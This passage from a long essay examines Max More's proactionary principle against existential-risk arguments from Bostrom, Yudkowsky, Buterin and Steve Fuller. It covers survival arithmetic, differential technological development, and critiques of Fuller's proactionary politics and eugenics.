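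In a footnote, Bostrom accepted the "core wisdom" of the precautionary principle, that people have to act on their best estimate of a risk even if it later turns out that there was no danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody was sure at the time, so Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk. He did not defend stronger readings of the principle, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, which he thought can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

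More's complaint that precaution always assumes the worst case doesn't apply to Bostrom either, because Bostrom rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He argued that since every option could end in extinction, people who followed maximin would act as if extinction were coming and simply enjoy the time left. His own rule of thumb was to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", one that avoids existential disaster. He also counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, because it would cut off most of what humanity could become. Complete and permanent relinquishment would therefore be an existential disaster by his definition.

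Bostrom and More were furthest apart on enforcement. Bostrom imagined a laboratory developing advanced nanotechnology when destructive self-copying machines were much easier to build than defences against them. Governments would have to restrict the technology until the defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should use force, including a pre-emptive strike if necessary. *Democratising Risk*, a later critique of research on existential risk, warns that the field poses a high "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. A pre-emptive strike on a nuclear power is an obvious example, and More's rule about counting the harm from a restriction would be useful there.

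### Yudkowsky's reply to the 2005 draft

Yudkowsky responded to the draft of *The Proactionary Principle* on 8 November 2005, less than six hours after More posted it. He then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and would later call for a halt to AI development. His reply addressed Finney's message about forecasting, but most of it was about the principle itself, which he accepted for medicines and rejected for extinction risks.

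He pointed out that humanity survives fifty-five million deaths every year, so it can survive the loss of a thousand people or even a million. It is therefore reasonable to weigh a drug's fatal side effects against the lives it saves and to aim for the fewest deaths. Borrowing a phrase from George Orwell, he called this an argument "too brutal for most people to face". Regulators who follow More's principle will occasionally approve a drug that causes thousands of deaths "in full public view", even after doing their analysis. He thought precaution causes far more deaths, but that hardly anyone notices them. He offered no figures, but this is true of the heart drug, where a three-year delay would cause 30,000 deaths that few people would blame on the regulator.

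He compared humanity to a person who does not age but would still die in an accident sooner or later. He argued that humanity has lasted this long only because it has never faced a significant recurring danger of extinction. Once such a danger exists, it "imposes a death sentence on humankind" unless the period of vulnerability is "bounded, and small". He concluded that More's principle was the creed of "someone who can never really be hurt".

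The argument depends on extinction ending the series of decisions. A regulator who approves a hundred drugs and is wrong about three can still save many lives overall, because the other ninety-seven make up for the losses. If one of the three mistakes kills everyone, there are no later gains to make up for it. A gamble that looks acceptable once can therefore be a terrible policy if repeated.

Yudkowsky also distinguished analyzing a risk from being safe from it. For example, an engineer who correctly reports that a bridge has a 30% chance of collapsing has done a good analysis, but the report doesn't make the bridge stronger. He thought that people write cost-benefit analyses partly to relieve their anxiety about a catastrophe or to avoid blame for one, and that preventing the catastrophe is far harder. He said he learned this from his own careful analysis of risks and benefits, when he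 realized that "Nature would have gone ahead and killed you anyway". Anyone can complete a risk analysis by putting numbers on their ignorance, but surviving requires knowing how the technology will actually behave, which people may not be able to find out in time.

Yudkowsky's criticism of More's procedure is a good one, but it applies to restrictive policies too. A regulator could publish the forecasts, consult disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and still approve a technology that destroys humanity. Governments could also sign a treaty and inspect every registered laboratory while the dangerous work continued elsewhere. The criticism is therefore a reason to distrust procedures in general, and a supporter of restraint would still have to show that a particular restriction would make people safer.

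More does not appear to have answered him in the thread. In an earlier message to the list, *AI safeguards*, More (2000) had planned a discussion called "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?", which was to cover whether safeguards were feasible. In his July 2005 lecture, More mentioned the "huge world-eating problems" that nanotechnology might cause. He also criticized precaution for discouraging people from learning by doing, and called Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of knowledge "frightening". But he objected mainly to the policing that relinquishment would require, and did not discuss how people could learn by doing from a problem that destroyed the world.

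He also added nothing about extinction to the 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, and he removed the clause that came closest, which had given risks to "human and other intelligent life" priority over risks to other species. Yudkowsky kept working on the problem. In June 2006 he sent the list his chapters on AI and on cognitive biases for a book that Bostrom was editing about global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*).

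### The arithmetic of a recurring risk

Yudkowsky's message contains no calculations, but the mathematics behind the "death sentence" is simple. If the risk of extinction is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the probability of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

With a constant risk of 1% a year, the probability of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The table compares this with other possibilities.

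| Yearly risk of extinction | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, falling by a hundredth each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% for 20 years, then none | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Reducing a constant risk to a tenth of its size only makes humanity last about ten times as long, but a risk that keeps falling quickly enough leaves a chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and their total never exceeds 10%. When the yearly risks are small, the probability of surviving indefinitely is roughly *e* to the power of minus their total, so a total of 10% gives about 90%. The total has to be finite for humanity to have any chance in the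 long run, and small for the chance to be good. This is why Yudkowsky wanted the period of danger to be both bounded and short.

The table assumes that the danger is real. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2% a year and a 50% chance that there is no risk. The average is still 1% in the first year, but the probability of surviving a century rises from 37% to 57%, and it never falls below 50% over any longer period. So someone who doubts that the danger exists can accept the arithmetic and still not expect extinction.

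Anyone who thinks that a new technology would end the period of danger could also cite Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to develop it quickly. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving two years at an annual risk of 5%, but only a 78% chance of surviving fifty years at 0.5%.

### The ten parts applied to extinction

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering whether to restrict research on a technology that is about thirty years away and might kill everyone. Nobody has seen it do any harm, and informed estimates of the probability that it will kill everyone range from 0.1% to 10%. The table applies the 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle* to this case.

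| Part | How it applies | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Burden of proof | The evidence is inconclusive, so whoever proposes the restriction loses | Against restraint |
| 2, 3 and 5. Objective, comprehensive and simple methods | They govern the analysis and leave the conclusion open | Neutral |
| 4. Affected parties | Everyone is affected, including people who would gain little from the technology | Slightly for restraint |
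| 6. Immediate over remote threats | The threat is thirty years away | Against restraint |
| 6. Known over hypothetical threats | Nobody has observed any harm | Against restraint |
| 6. More certain over less certain threats | The probability is low and disputed | Against restraint |
| 6. Irreversible over transient effects | Extinction is permanent | For restraint |
| 7. Significant probability and severity | The harm is severe, but 0.1% may not count as significant | Unclear |
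| 7. Discount for adaptation | Nobody can adapt to being dead, so there is no discount | For restraint |
| 8. People's own trade-offs | Nobody can opt out of extinction, so individual choice isn't feasible | Neutral |
| 9. Same basis as natural risks | An asteroid with the same odds would justify precautions | For restraint |
| 10. Timely review | A review has to come before the technology can do harm | For restraint |

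Part 9 is more helpful to supporters of restraint than More probably intended. He wrote it because he thought people exaggerate technological risks and overlook natural ones. But if astronomers announced that an asteroid had a 2% chance of destroying humanity in thirty years, few people would dismiss the threat as remote and hypothetical. A critic could reply that astronomers calculate orbits from well-tested physics, whereas a 2% estimate for an untried technology may be little more than a guess. That is a fair reason to trust the estimate less, but the true risk could be higher as well as lower.

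It is harder to tell how the clauses rank when they conflict. More introduced the priorities in part 6 with the words "prioritize decision criteria as follows", which suggests that the earlier ones outrank the later ones. Immediate threats would then come before irreversible ones, and officials would put extinction near the bottom. But in the last item, More tells officials to prefer the measure with "the highest expectation value". That would put extinction near the top, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, far more than a threat that is certain to kill 100,000. In the same sentence, he gives them an incompatible instruction to find the highest value by putting more certain threats first, which would lead them to deal with the 100,000 deaths.

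The most charitable reading is that the priorities are shortcuts. Most threats that officials compare do not differ in severity by a factor of millions, so dealing with the more certain one first will usually prevent more harm. In the rare exceptions, officials should compare the expected number of deaths from each threat. The opening paragraph of the 2005 draft supports this reading by recommending measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts". By 2008 More had replaced that paragraph with shorter mottos such as "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open". Part 7 still requires proportionate measures, but only once a restriction has met its test of significant probability.

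Another response is that part 6 applies only to a choice "among measures to ameliorate unwanted side effects". It would then govern how officials spend limited money and attention, but not whether they may restrict something. Licensing a few laboratories would take little away from cancer screening, so a government could do both. The decision would then depend on part 7, and on whether the probability is "significant", for which More never specified a number. A threshold of 5% would exclude about half of the range from 0.1% to 10%, while a threshold of 0.1% would include all of it. The obvious remedy is a threshold that falls as the possible harm grows, but More's wording doesn't include one.

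At least one sympathetic reader took the principle as a reason to dismiss such threats. Econlib picked out the preference for known threats as one of the best parts of the principle, just after recalling its own defence of "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters". Scepticism is a sensible starting point, because most predicted disasters never happen. But that record is weaker evidence about extinction, since anyone alive to check will find that every past prediction of human extinction has failed.

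Holbrook and Briggle might not mind that the text leaves the ranking open. They distinguish letting a principle guide an action from letting it determine the action, which they argue undermines people's autonomy. Their view is reasonable for the heart drug, where More's instructions mostly lead to the same answer. But for extinction risk, two conscientious officials could both follow the text and reach opposite conclusions, depending on how seriously they already took the threat.

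The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed rules that could fill the gap. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argued that regulators should buy an "option" to prevent a harm later when it is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. In the example, the government could leave research free for now but pay for a register of laboratories and the means to shut them down. This resembles the timely review in part 10, so More could have accepted it easily. But an option is useful only if some warning comes before the disaster. Sunstein also proposed special precautions against worst-case scenarios when the outcome could be catastrophic. That rule would help even without a warning, but accepting it would have meant conceding most of Yudkowsky's objection.

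### Differential technological development

Bostrom wanted an alternative to both relinquishing dangerous technologies and developing everything as fast as possible. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with self-copying nanomachines "even a single breach could be terminal". But people can influence how quickly technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

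This proposal allows general progress to continue, which should appeal to More. He had already recommended faster work on defences in his answer to Joy, and Bostrom added the idea of deliberately delaying dangerous technologies. If a weapon arrives in 2030, a defence arrives in 2050, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year in between, the total risk is about 18%. Either delaying the weapon by ten years or developing the defence ten years earlier reduces this to about 10%. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that there was no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the enormous epidemics in the New World.

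Bostrom may have been too pessimistic about bans. Sandberg found that none of the bans he surveyed was completely effective, but some had worked fairly well. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. In the same decade the US government failed to contain strong encryption, partly because computer code is easy to move. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) compares a ban to the lock on a house, which is worth having although it won't stop a determined burglar. The comparison fits technologies where each breach does limited harm, but it is less reassuring for a machine that could destroy the biosphere after one breach.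 Even then, a ban might allow time to build a defence.

The main difficulty is knowing in advance which technologies will be protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that felt safe behind one might be more willing to strike first, and its enemies might attack before the shield was finished. Nielsen found that well-informed people also disagree about whether devices that connect brains to computers would be protective. Some think the devices would obviously help people keep up with AI, while others think governments or companies would obviously use them to control people.

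In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", although he also ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction. He thought humanity would have to face this danger eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up defences against nanomachines. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective.

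Suppose, using invented numbers, that other technologies carry a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligence would end, and that building one now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Building it now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting fifty years exposes humanity to about a 10% risk of extinction from the other technologies. If safety research during that time reduces the danger from superintelligence to 5%, the overall chance of survival rises to 86%, so waiting is better. If the research only reduces the danger to 15%, the overall chance falls to 77%, so building now is better. Whether to speed up or slow down superintelligence therefore depends on how much the research would achieve, and nobody can know that before doing it.

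One response is to classify pieces of research instead of whole technologies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who proposed that AI safety should progress faster than AI capability. This avoids having to decide whether AI as a whole is protective. But someone must still distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard when a method that makes a system more obedient also makes it more useful and so attracts more investment.

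Low-emission energy is a more encouraging precedent, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use it as their model in *Differential technology development*. But governments could see which energy sources were protective because scientists had already identified the harm from fossil fuels. With a new technology, as Sandberg points out, people are rarely aware of the stakes when they could have the most influence. Nielsen recommends that independent groups keep re-evaluating which technologies reduce risk, possibly using prediction markets. This would catch some mistakes, but it brings back a limited form of trial and error, and the mistakes would have to show up before they became fatal.

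### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay that adapts Bostrom's idea. He called his philosophy "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. Its starting point is close to More's. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes him as writing that the costs of even a decade of delay are "incredibly high", and that he is "very uneasy about arguments to slow down technology or human progress". But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit will automatically lead people to the right technologies, so he thinks they have to deliberately favour those that make defence easier than attack.

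Buterin relies much more than Bostrom on speeding up technological development, and much less on giving anyone the power to stop it. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends surveillance technology to reduce risk, although he wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities in return. Buterin fears that surveillance combined with AI could let a tiny elite keep "an iron fist over an entire country", and he distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that they will use it wisely. His favourite example of a place that favours defence is Switzerland, which is hard to invade, easy to trade with and, in his view, unusually free.

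Buterin also had some experience of how hard it is for a decentralized group to restrain anything. He had advised a scheme that based the size of each project's grant partly on how many people contributed to it. When some of the money went to controversial social media personalities, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's grant as well as to increase it, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that people find it much easier to agree on what to support than on what to punish. If he is right, this is a practical argument for funding defences first, whatever one thinks about bans. Who would pay for them remains an open question, and Nielsen notes that Buterin doesn't say how markets would have to change.

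Buterin makes an exception for AI. He argues that it is "fundamentally different from other tech" because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans, and that it could cause their extinction. This is an early and clear statement of the AI exception by someone who otherwise shares More's enthusiasm for technology. AI is also where his general strategy is least certain to work, since nobody has shown that any defence would hold against an opponent much more intelligent than its designers.

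The same problem could arise without superintelligence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Some would be harmless if people had already developed the right defence, such as immunity to a particular pathogen. Others might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. Changing the order of inventions would do little against a dominant recipe, and Nielsen thinks the only protection might be to suppress the research that leads to it, which is close to what Joy proposed in 2000.

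## Steve Fuller's proactionary politics, 2011 to 2019

More wrote his principle for officials who judge one technology at a time. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, turned it into a political position about how much risk a society should take and what it owes to the people who lose out. He developed it in a trilogy that began in 2011 and ended with *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), which he wrote with Veronika Lipińska of Warwick's law department. Fuller also addressed Bostrom's argument about extinction, which More had mostly not discussed.

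### From left and right to up and down

Fuller (2012) predicted that the main political divide would turn by 90 degrees. The right contained traditionalists and libertarians, he argued, and the left contained communitarians and technocrats. He expected the traditionalists and communitarians to unite around precaution, and the libertarians and technocrats around the proactionary principle. He called the precautionary camp "down" because it looks to the earth, and the proactionary camp "up" because it looks to the heavens. The vocabulary was already about forty years old. The futurist FM-2030 had coined the term "Up-Wingers", according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*.

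Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a genetically modified wheat. A traditionalist may oppose it because her family has always saved its own seed, and a communitarian because he doesn't want his village to depend on a seed company. A libertarian may support it because farmers should be free to buy what they like, and a technocrat because state scientists expect it to feed more people. Fuller's camps fit this dispute well, but the libertarian and the technocrat will disagree as soon as someone proposes subsidizing the wheat, which is an ordinary left-right argument. In *Up Vs Down is the new Left vs Right*, a member of the discussion site LessWrong recommended Fuller's idea but suspected that alliances between interest groups explain politics better than any spectrum.

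David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, doubted that the divide is new, since the British left had long contained both romantics such as William Morris and technocrats such as the Fabians. They thought that up and down could replace left and right only if technology abolished scarcity, for example through 3D printers that supplied everyone with medicine, food and houses. Until then, people will keep arguing about who gets what. Thomas (2025) has traced growing connections between "up" politics and political power. That suggests Fuller was right about the "up" camp's prospects, although left and right have not gone away.

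The AI exception is harder to fit on Fuller's line from down to up, which has no obvious place for someone who wants much longer lives and settlements in space but also wants governments to stop the most advanced AI. The LessWrong post called the site, which Yudkowsky had founded, "a very Up community". In his response to Bostrom, Fuller in effect moved him to the down end.

### The argument of The Proactionary Imperative

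Fuller and Lipińska start with this ideological divide and trace it to two ideas of what humans are. According to the review *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, they place Darwin, who treated humans as one animal among others, on the precautionary side, along with the philosopher Peter Singer, who wants people to give other animals more moral weight. Their own proactionary side holds that humans are special because no other animal tries to transcend its nature. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, quotes a passage in which precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcomes, while proactionary ones "promote the best available opportunities". Taken literally, the proactionary approach is as lopsided as the maximin rule that Bostrom rejected, because it considers only the best outcome and would justify buying every lottery ticket.

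The second chapter is about theology. Fuller, an unorthodox Christian, credits the medieval theologian Duns Scotus with narrowing the gap between God and humanity. Earlier theologians had mostly held that God is unlike anything people know. If human intelligence differs from God's only in degree, people can hope to take over the work of creation and improve it, starting with themselves. Scalambrino notes that Fuller raised a complication in a 2012 lecture. Humans might discover how nature works locally without understanding how their discoveries affect the wider ecology. They would then have some of a god's power without the foresight. David and Meredith add that Christians have also understood their role as looking after nature, and that with several options available, "none is 'imperative'".

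The third chapter tries to rehabilitate eugenics, the attempt to improve the inherited traits of a population. Fuller and Lipińska write of their own proposals, "Yes, this is eugenics." They reject both the old coercive, state-run kind and a free market in designer babies. Their models are the progressive reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Fuller (2016), in *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, later gave the example of Ronald Fisher, a Calvinist and eugenicist who put natural selection into mathematical form. As Fuller presents Fisher's view, a couple would ask whether another child was likely to benefit everyone, much as a responsible citizen votes for the good of society.

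The comparison with voting is strained, because voters can reverse a bad tax at the next election. The couple would also have little information to guide them. *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* cites the writer Ramez Naam, who supports human enhancement but points out that thousands of genes influence traits such as intelligence, and that changing them might raise the risk of schizophrenia.

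In the fourth chapter, Fuller and Lipińska propose a legal framework. They complain that European policy is based on the presumption that "we should always worry about who will be harmed before who will ...", however many people are on each side. They want the welfare state to teach people about the risks they already take, and they want to change who owns genes. A patent can give a company exclusive use of a gene and leave nothing for the person it came from. They think refusing all such patents would be no better, because people would then have no law to invoke against abuse. They propose "hedgenetics", a collective right of ownership for people who share a genetic inheritance. For example, if 5,000 villagers carried a rare variant that protects against diabetes, they could jointly license it to drug companies and share the income.

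David and Meredith found this paradoxical. They asked why genes should be called intellectual property at all if the point is to keep them out of corporate hands by passing them into the public domain. Scalambrino worried that a legislature might allow patents on genetic information but never go on to give ownership to the people who carry the genes. Companies could then profit from the villagers' genes more securely than before.

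The book ends with a manifesto. In passages from the book quoted in a review that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, Fuller and Lipińska call for "mass surveillance and experimentation" and openly accept that many people may have been "used or sacrificed for science". They want society to honour these people in roughly the way it honours fallen soldiers.

### How Fuller differs from More

Fuller gives the state an active role, whereas More mostly wanted it not to interfere. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), written for a handbook from a centre-left British think tank, Fuller blamed the philosopher John Rawls for basing the welfare state on fear. Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose rules that protected them from very bad outcomes, even if those rules also limited how well they could do. Fuller wanted a welfare state that would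 help people take risks by monitoring experiments, publicizing the results and compensating those who are harmed. An earlier article, excerpted in *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021), calls this "securitized risk taking".

Suppose a million patients take the heart drug that saves 10,000 lives a year and may kill 500, and a public fund pays $1 million to the family of each person the drug kills. Compensating for 500 deaths would cost $500 million a year, or $500 per patient. Under More's rule of restitution, the families might first have to prove in court who was responsible, but the fund could pay them without a trial. This seems an improvement on More's rule, and it could also help people living near a polluting gas well. But Fuller doesn't specify who would pay into the fund, and if the drug company doesn't, it has less reason to make the drug safer.

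More's position on consent is clearer than Fuller's, because under More's rule a patient could decline the drug. Fuller also values consent up to a point, since he would measure progress by "how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater levels of risk". But a government that adopted this measure would have a reason to press people into accepting more risk. Fuller also asks people to treat everything they value as negotiable, "including their own lives". According to *Meditations on a Theme* (Hewitt, 2020), he even considered in his *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019) whether to lift the taboo on suicide, as a gift to the remaining population. More, a libertarian, and Fuller, a self-described left-winger, both speak of freedom, but only More's version gives individuals a dependable right to refuse.

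More and Fuller disagree most deeply about losses. More thinks officials should avoid deaths from new drugs if they can. Fuller concluded from the violent experiments of the past that "comparable levels of risk-taking should be encouraged" in future, with better monitoring and compensation. If safer cars halved road deaths, More would count the lives saved as a gain. Fuller would presumably do the same, but he would also see room for more experiments elsewhere.

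Fuller's position draws on theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows suffering. In his 2016 article, he defends theodicy as a guide for policy and describes a Protestant tradition in which compassion is not a virtue in itself. In this tradition, the important thing for someone who suffers is to understand that "one's plight serves a higher purpose". A patient who shares Fuller's faith might find that consoling, but a regulator could not offer it as an argument to someone who doesn't.

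### Who bears the risks

An experiment can benefit society while harming its subjects. A treatment that kills 100 people in trials and later saves 10,000 looks good in total, but it looks worse if the 100 were poor patients with no other access to a doctor. The bioethicist Carl Elliott centred his review on this problem, writing that "the real issue is who exactly is expected to take those risks". He recalled the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent a condition of medical research. He saw little sign that Fuller and Lipińska knew how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities.

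Fuller's proposals for compensation are a partial reply, but compensating the men at Tuskegee afterwards would not have made the study acceptable, because they did not know what the researchers were doing to them. David and Meredith raised a milder form of this problem when they observed that Fuller and Lipińska invite everyone to invest their money and bodies in science "regardless of the disparity in the information" people have. A biologist and a cleaner, for example, might sign the same consent form with very different ideas of what could go wrong.

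David and Meredith's review was part of a symposium in the journal *Sociology*, to which Hauskeller (2015) and Chernilo (2016) also contributed. Though critical, they saw value in the attempt to rethink justice for a future with enhancement, and they thought markets and laboratories would not by themselves ensure fair access to it. Fuller and Lipińska do at least ask how poor people could share in the benefits, a question More barely addresses in the ten parts of his principle.

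*God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* questions whether looser rules on human experiments would speed up medicine. The reviewer argues that if they did, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the world's most medically advanced countries. The comparison is crude, since those countries differed from the West in many other ways. But Fuller and Lipińska needed some evidence that the sacrifices would speed up progress, and the reviewer found that they had only assumed this. He also noticed that they hardly discuss protections for children, who can't consent to genetic changes and would live with them longest.

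Fuller gave his fullest reply on eugenics in the 2016 article, addressed to his critic William Lynch. He conceded that past policies were "unfortunate", and that even eugenicists in welfare states had worked with crude ideas of ability and disability. Yet he thought the Nazi atrocities "cloud our judgement" and that eugenics was still taking humanity to "a better place". His concession damages his case more than he allowed. If well-meaning democratic governments misjudged which traits to favour, the difficulty lies partly in the task itself, not only in what the Nazis did.

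Frodeman (2020), in *Blank and Pitiless*, charged Fuller with overselling the benefits of technology in general and underestimating its harm. According to Frodeman, Fuller usually responded by appealing to the proactionary principle, the idea that people should leap before they look. That appeal expresses a willingness to take risks but doesn't show that the risks are small. In 2015, Fuller likened opponents of transhumanism to zombies. Roden (2015), in *Politics as Zombie Warfare*, replied that anyone who stops treating opponents as rational beings has betrayed the humanism that transhumanists hope to continue.

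### Fuller's case against existential risk

Fuller answered Bostrom in two essays for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The first, from 2015, also appeared on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. It responds to Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that aims only to collect paper clips and takes over the planet to do so, destroying humanity in the process. Fuller found this way of thinking "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He wrote that Bostrom "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity" and asks how to prevent the worst instead of what a radical change might make possible.

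Fuller also thought that Bostrom had picked the wrong disaster, because a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone. He took his approach from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties. Kahn asked how people would rebuild after a war that killed perhaps a quarter or half of the world's population, and which technologies they would need the next day. In his 2016 essay for the IEET, Fuller argued that preparing to rebuild is politically easier than preventing the war, for instance by giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally.

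The preparations can also be useful if the war never happens. Fuller's main example is the internet, which he described as a network built to keep working if a nuclear attack destroyed the telephone system. "We win even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens," he concluded. He also credited Kahn's scenarios with social benefits, including support in the 1960s for racially mixed marriages and for buildings accessible to disabled people. He offered no evidence for this, and the civil rights movement is a more obvious explanation for the change in attitudes to marriage.

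If the catastrophe did happen, Fuller expected the survivors to recover quickly. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued that countries that industrialize late can do it faster because they learn from the pioneers. Fuller thought survivors would have the same advantage over the civilization they had lost. But late industrializers had another large advantage that he overlooks, which is that they could buy machines and hire engineers from countries that were still functioning. Fuller's advice to build a society that is easy to repair, rather than one designed to withstand every expected shock, is more persuasive, although in 2015 he had praised the Cold War for the opposite habit of "overdesign".

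Fuller also objected that Bostrom draws a sharp line between people and machines, and asked "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" He argued that if human minds can move into computers, then being human does not require the body of *Homo sapiens*. Another objection was that people adapt their values to new technologies, as they did when cars replaced horses, and that later generations often approve of changes their parents would have resisted.

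Fuller compared the concern with existential risk to Pascal's wager, as More had done with Joy's argument in 2000. He wrote that in both cases, the severity of the outcome makes up psychologically for its low probability. He believed that Bostrom overestimates people's power to build something that would kill everyone and underestimates their ability to recover from their mistakes.

### Whether the argument survives a total loss

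Fuller has a good case about partial catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a disaster that kills half of humanity, and a 1% chance of extinction. With eight billion people, that means 400 million expected deaths from the partial disaster and 80 million from extinction. Anyone who counts only people now alive should then worry more about the partial disaster, and food stores or easily repaired power grids would help in many versions of it. But the 80 million expected deaths from extinction are still worth preventing, and stored food would be no help once everyone had died.

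The promise of useful inventions isn't a reason to favour preparation over prevention. The agency that built the forerunner of the internet mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers, although an engineer at RAND did design a network to survive a nuclear attack. Prevention has produced useful by-products too. In the 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of seismographs to help detect secret nuclear tests, and its records helped geologists confirm that the continents move.

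The peaceful end of the Cold War does not show that Kahn's approach was safe, either. If the chance of a nuclear war had been one in three, there would still have been a two in three chance of a peaceful ending. Besides preparing for the aftermath of a war, governments also signed treaties that limited nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, which may have helped prevent one.

Fuller's favourite image of humanity is a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". Suppose the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet and doubles her stake when she wins. If she stakes a fifth of her money every time, even ten losses in a row leave her with about 11% of it, and she can learn from them. If she stakes everything, her money grows by 20% a round on average, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any left after ten rounds. Risking extinction means staking everything,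 so by Fuller's own standard humanity should refuse such a bet. His principle therefore contains an exception for extinction that he never acknowledged.

He can avoid this only by insisting that humans can't build anything that would kill everyone. He asserted this in 2016 without arguing for it, and his position requires near certainty that it is true. Someone might be 95% sure Fuller is right, but think that if he is wrong, superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone. That person should put the overall risk at 1%, which is large enough to matter even without the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager.

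If human minds survived in machines, as they would in Fuller's cyborgs, the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a total loss. Bostrom could agree, since he wants to protect humanity's future potential. In the paper-clip example, however, nothing recognizably human survives. People would have to merge with machines before a dangerous one appeared, and Fuller gives no reason to expect that they would.

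The argument that later generations will come to accept a change also assumes that there will be later generations. Fuller ended the 2015 essay by admitting that people who "fail to survive the transition" might not judge it a success. He treated this as a qualification, but it is the whole objection to a transition that nobody survives. The same objection applies to the last chapter of *Nietzschean Meditations*, "Mass Extinction and Creative Destruction". In economics, creative destruction means that new firms replace old ones, and it works because the customers, workers and ideas outlast the bankrupt companies.

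### Fuller on AI since 2023

When ChatGPT became widely known, Fuller welcomed it as a challenge. He wrote in 2023 that people should give up their prejudice in favour of carbon-based minds and raise their own standards, because much of what passes for human intelligence is routine. He expected AI to replace routine work in law, medicine and universities, and thought the open question was whether anyone would manage the transition.

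Fuller was less dismissive of catastrophe than he had been in 2016, and now accepted that AI could endanger the whole species if it became well enough integrated into enough parts of life. He doubted this would happen, because many different companies were building AI and a single system was unlikely to run everything, except perhaps in China. He also argued that even a global disaster involving AI would be the fault of designers who had failed to foresee a bug, and would not prove that the AI was superintelligent.

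Competition reduces the danger that one faulty system causes a total collapse, but it doesn't help much if the competing systems share a flaw or their makers cut corners to stay ahead of each other. The distinction between a bug and a superintelligence matters for assigning blame, but a government deciding whether to restrict frontier AI has to consider how likely and how large the disaster would be, whichever way it is described.

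In a conversation recorded at Warwick in November 2025 for Futures Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, Fuller talked about AI mainly as a research tool. He rejected the picture of AI as a foreign entity that might eat people's minds, because people have already fed their minds to it through everything they have written. By his estimate, about 80% of academic publications go largely uncited or unread. He thought AI could search all of them without the academic habit of following fashionable topics, and so recover unused knowledge. This may be too optimistic, since a system that learns from existing texts will tend to absorb what those texts repeat most often. Recovering unused knowledge is a much more modest hope than the god-like self-improvement of 2014, and it would not require sacrificing anyone for science.

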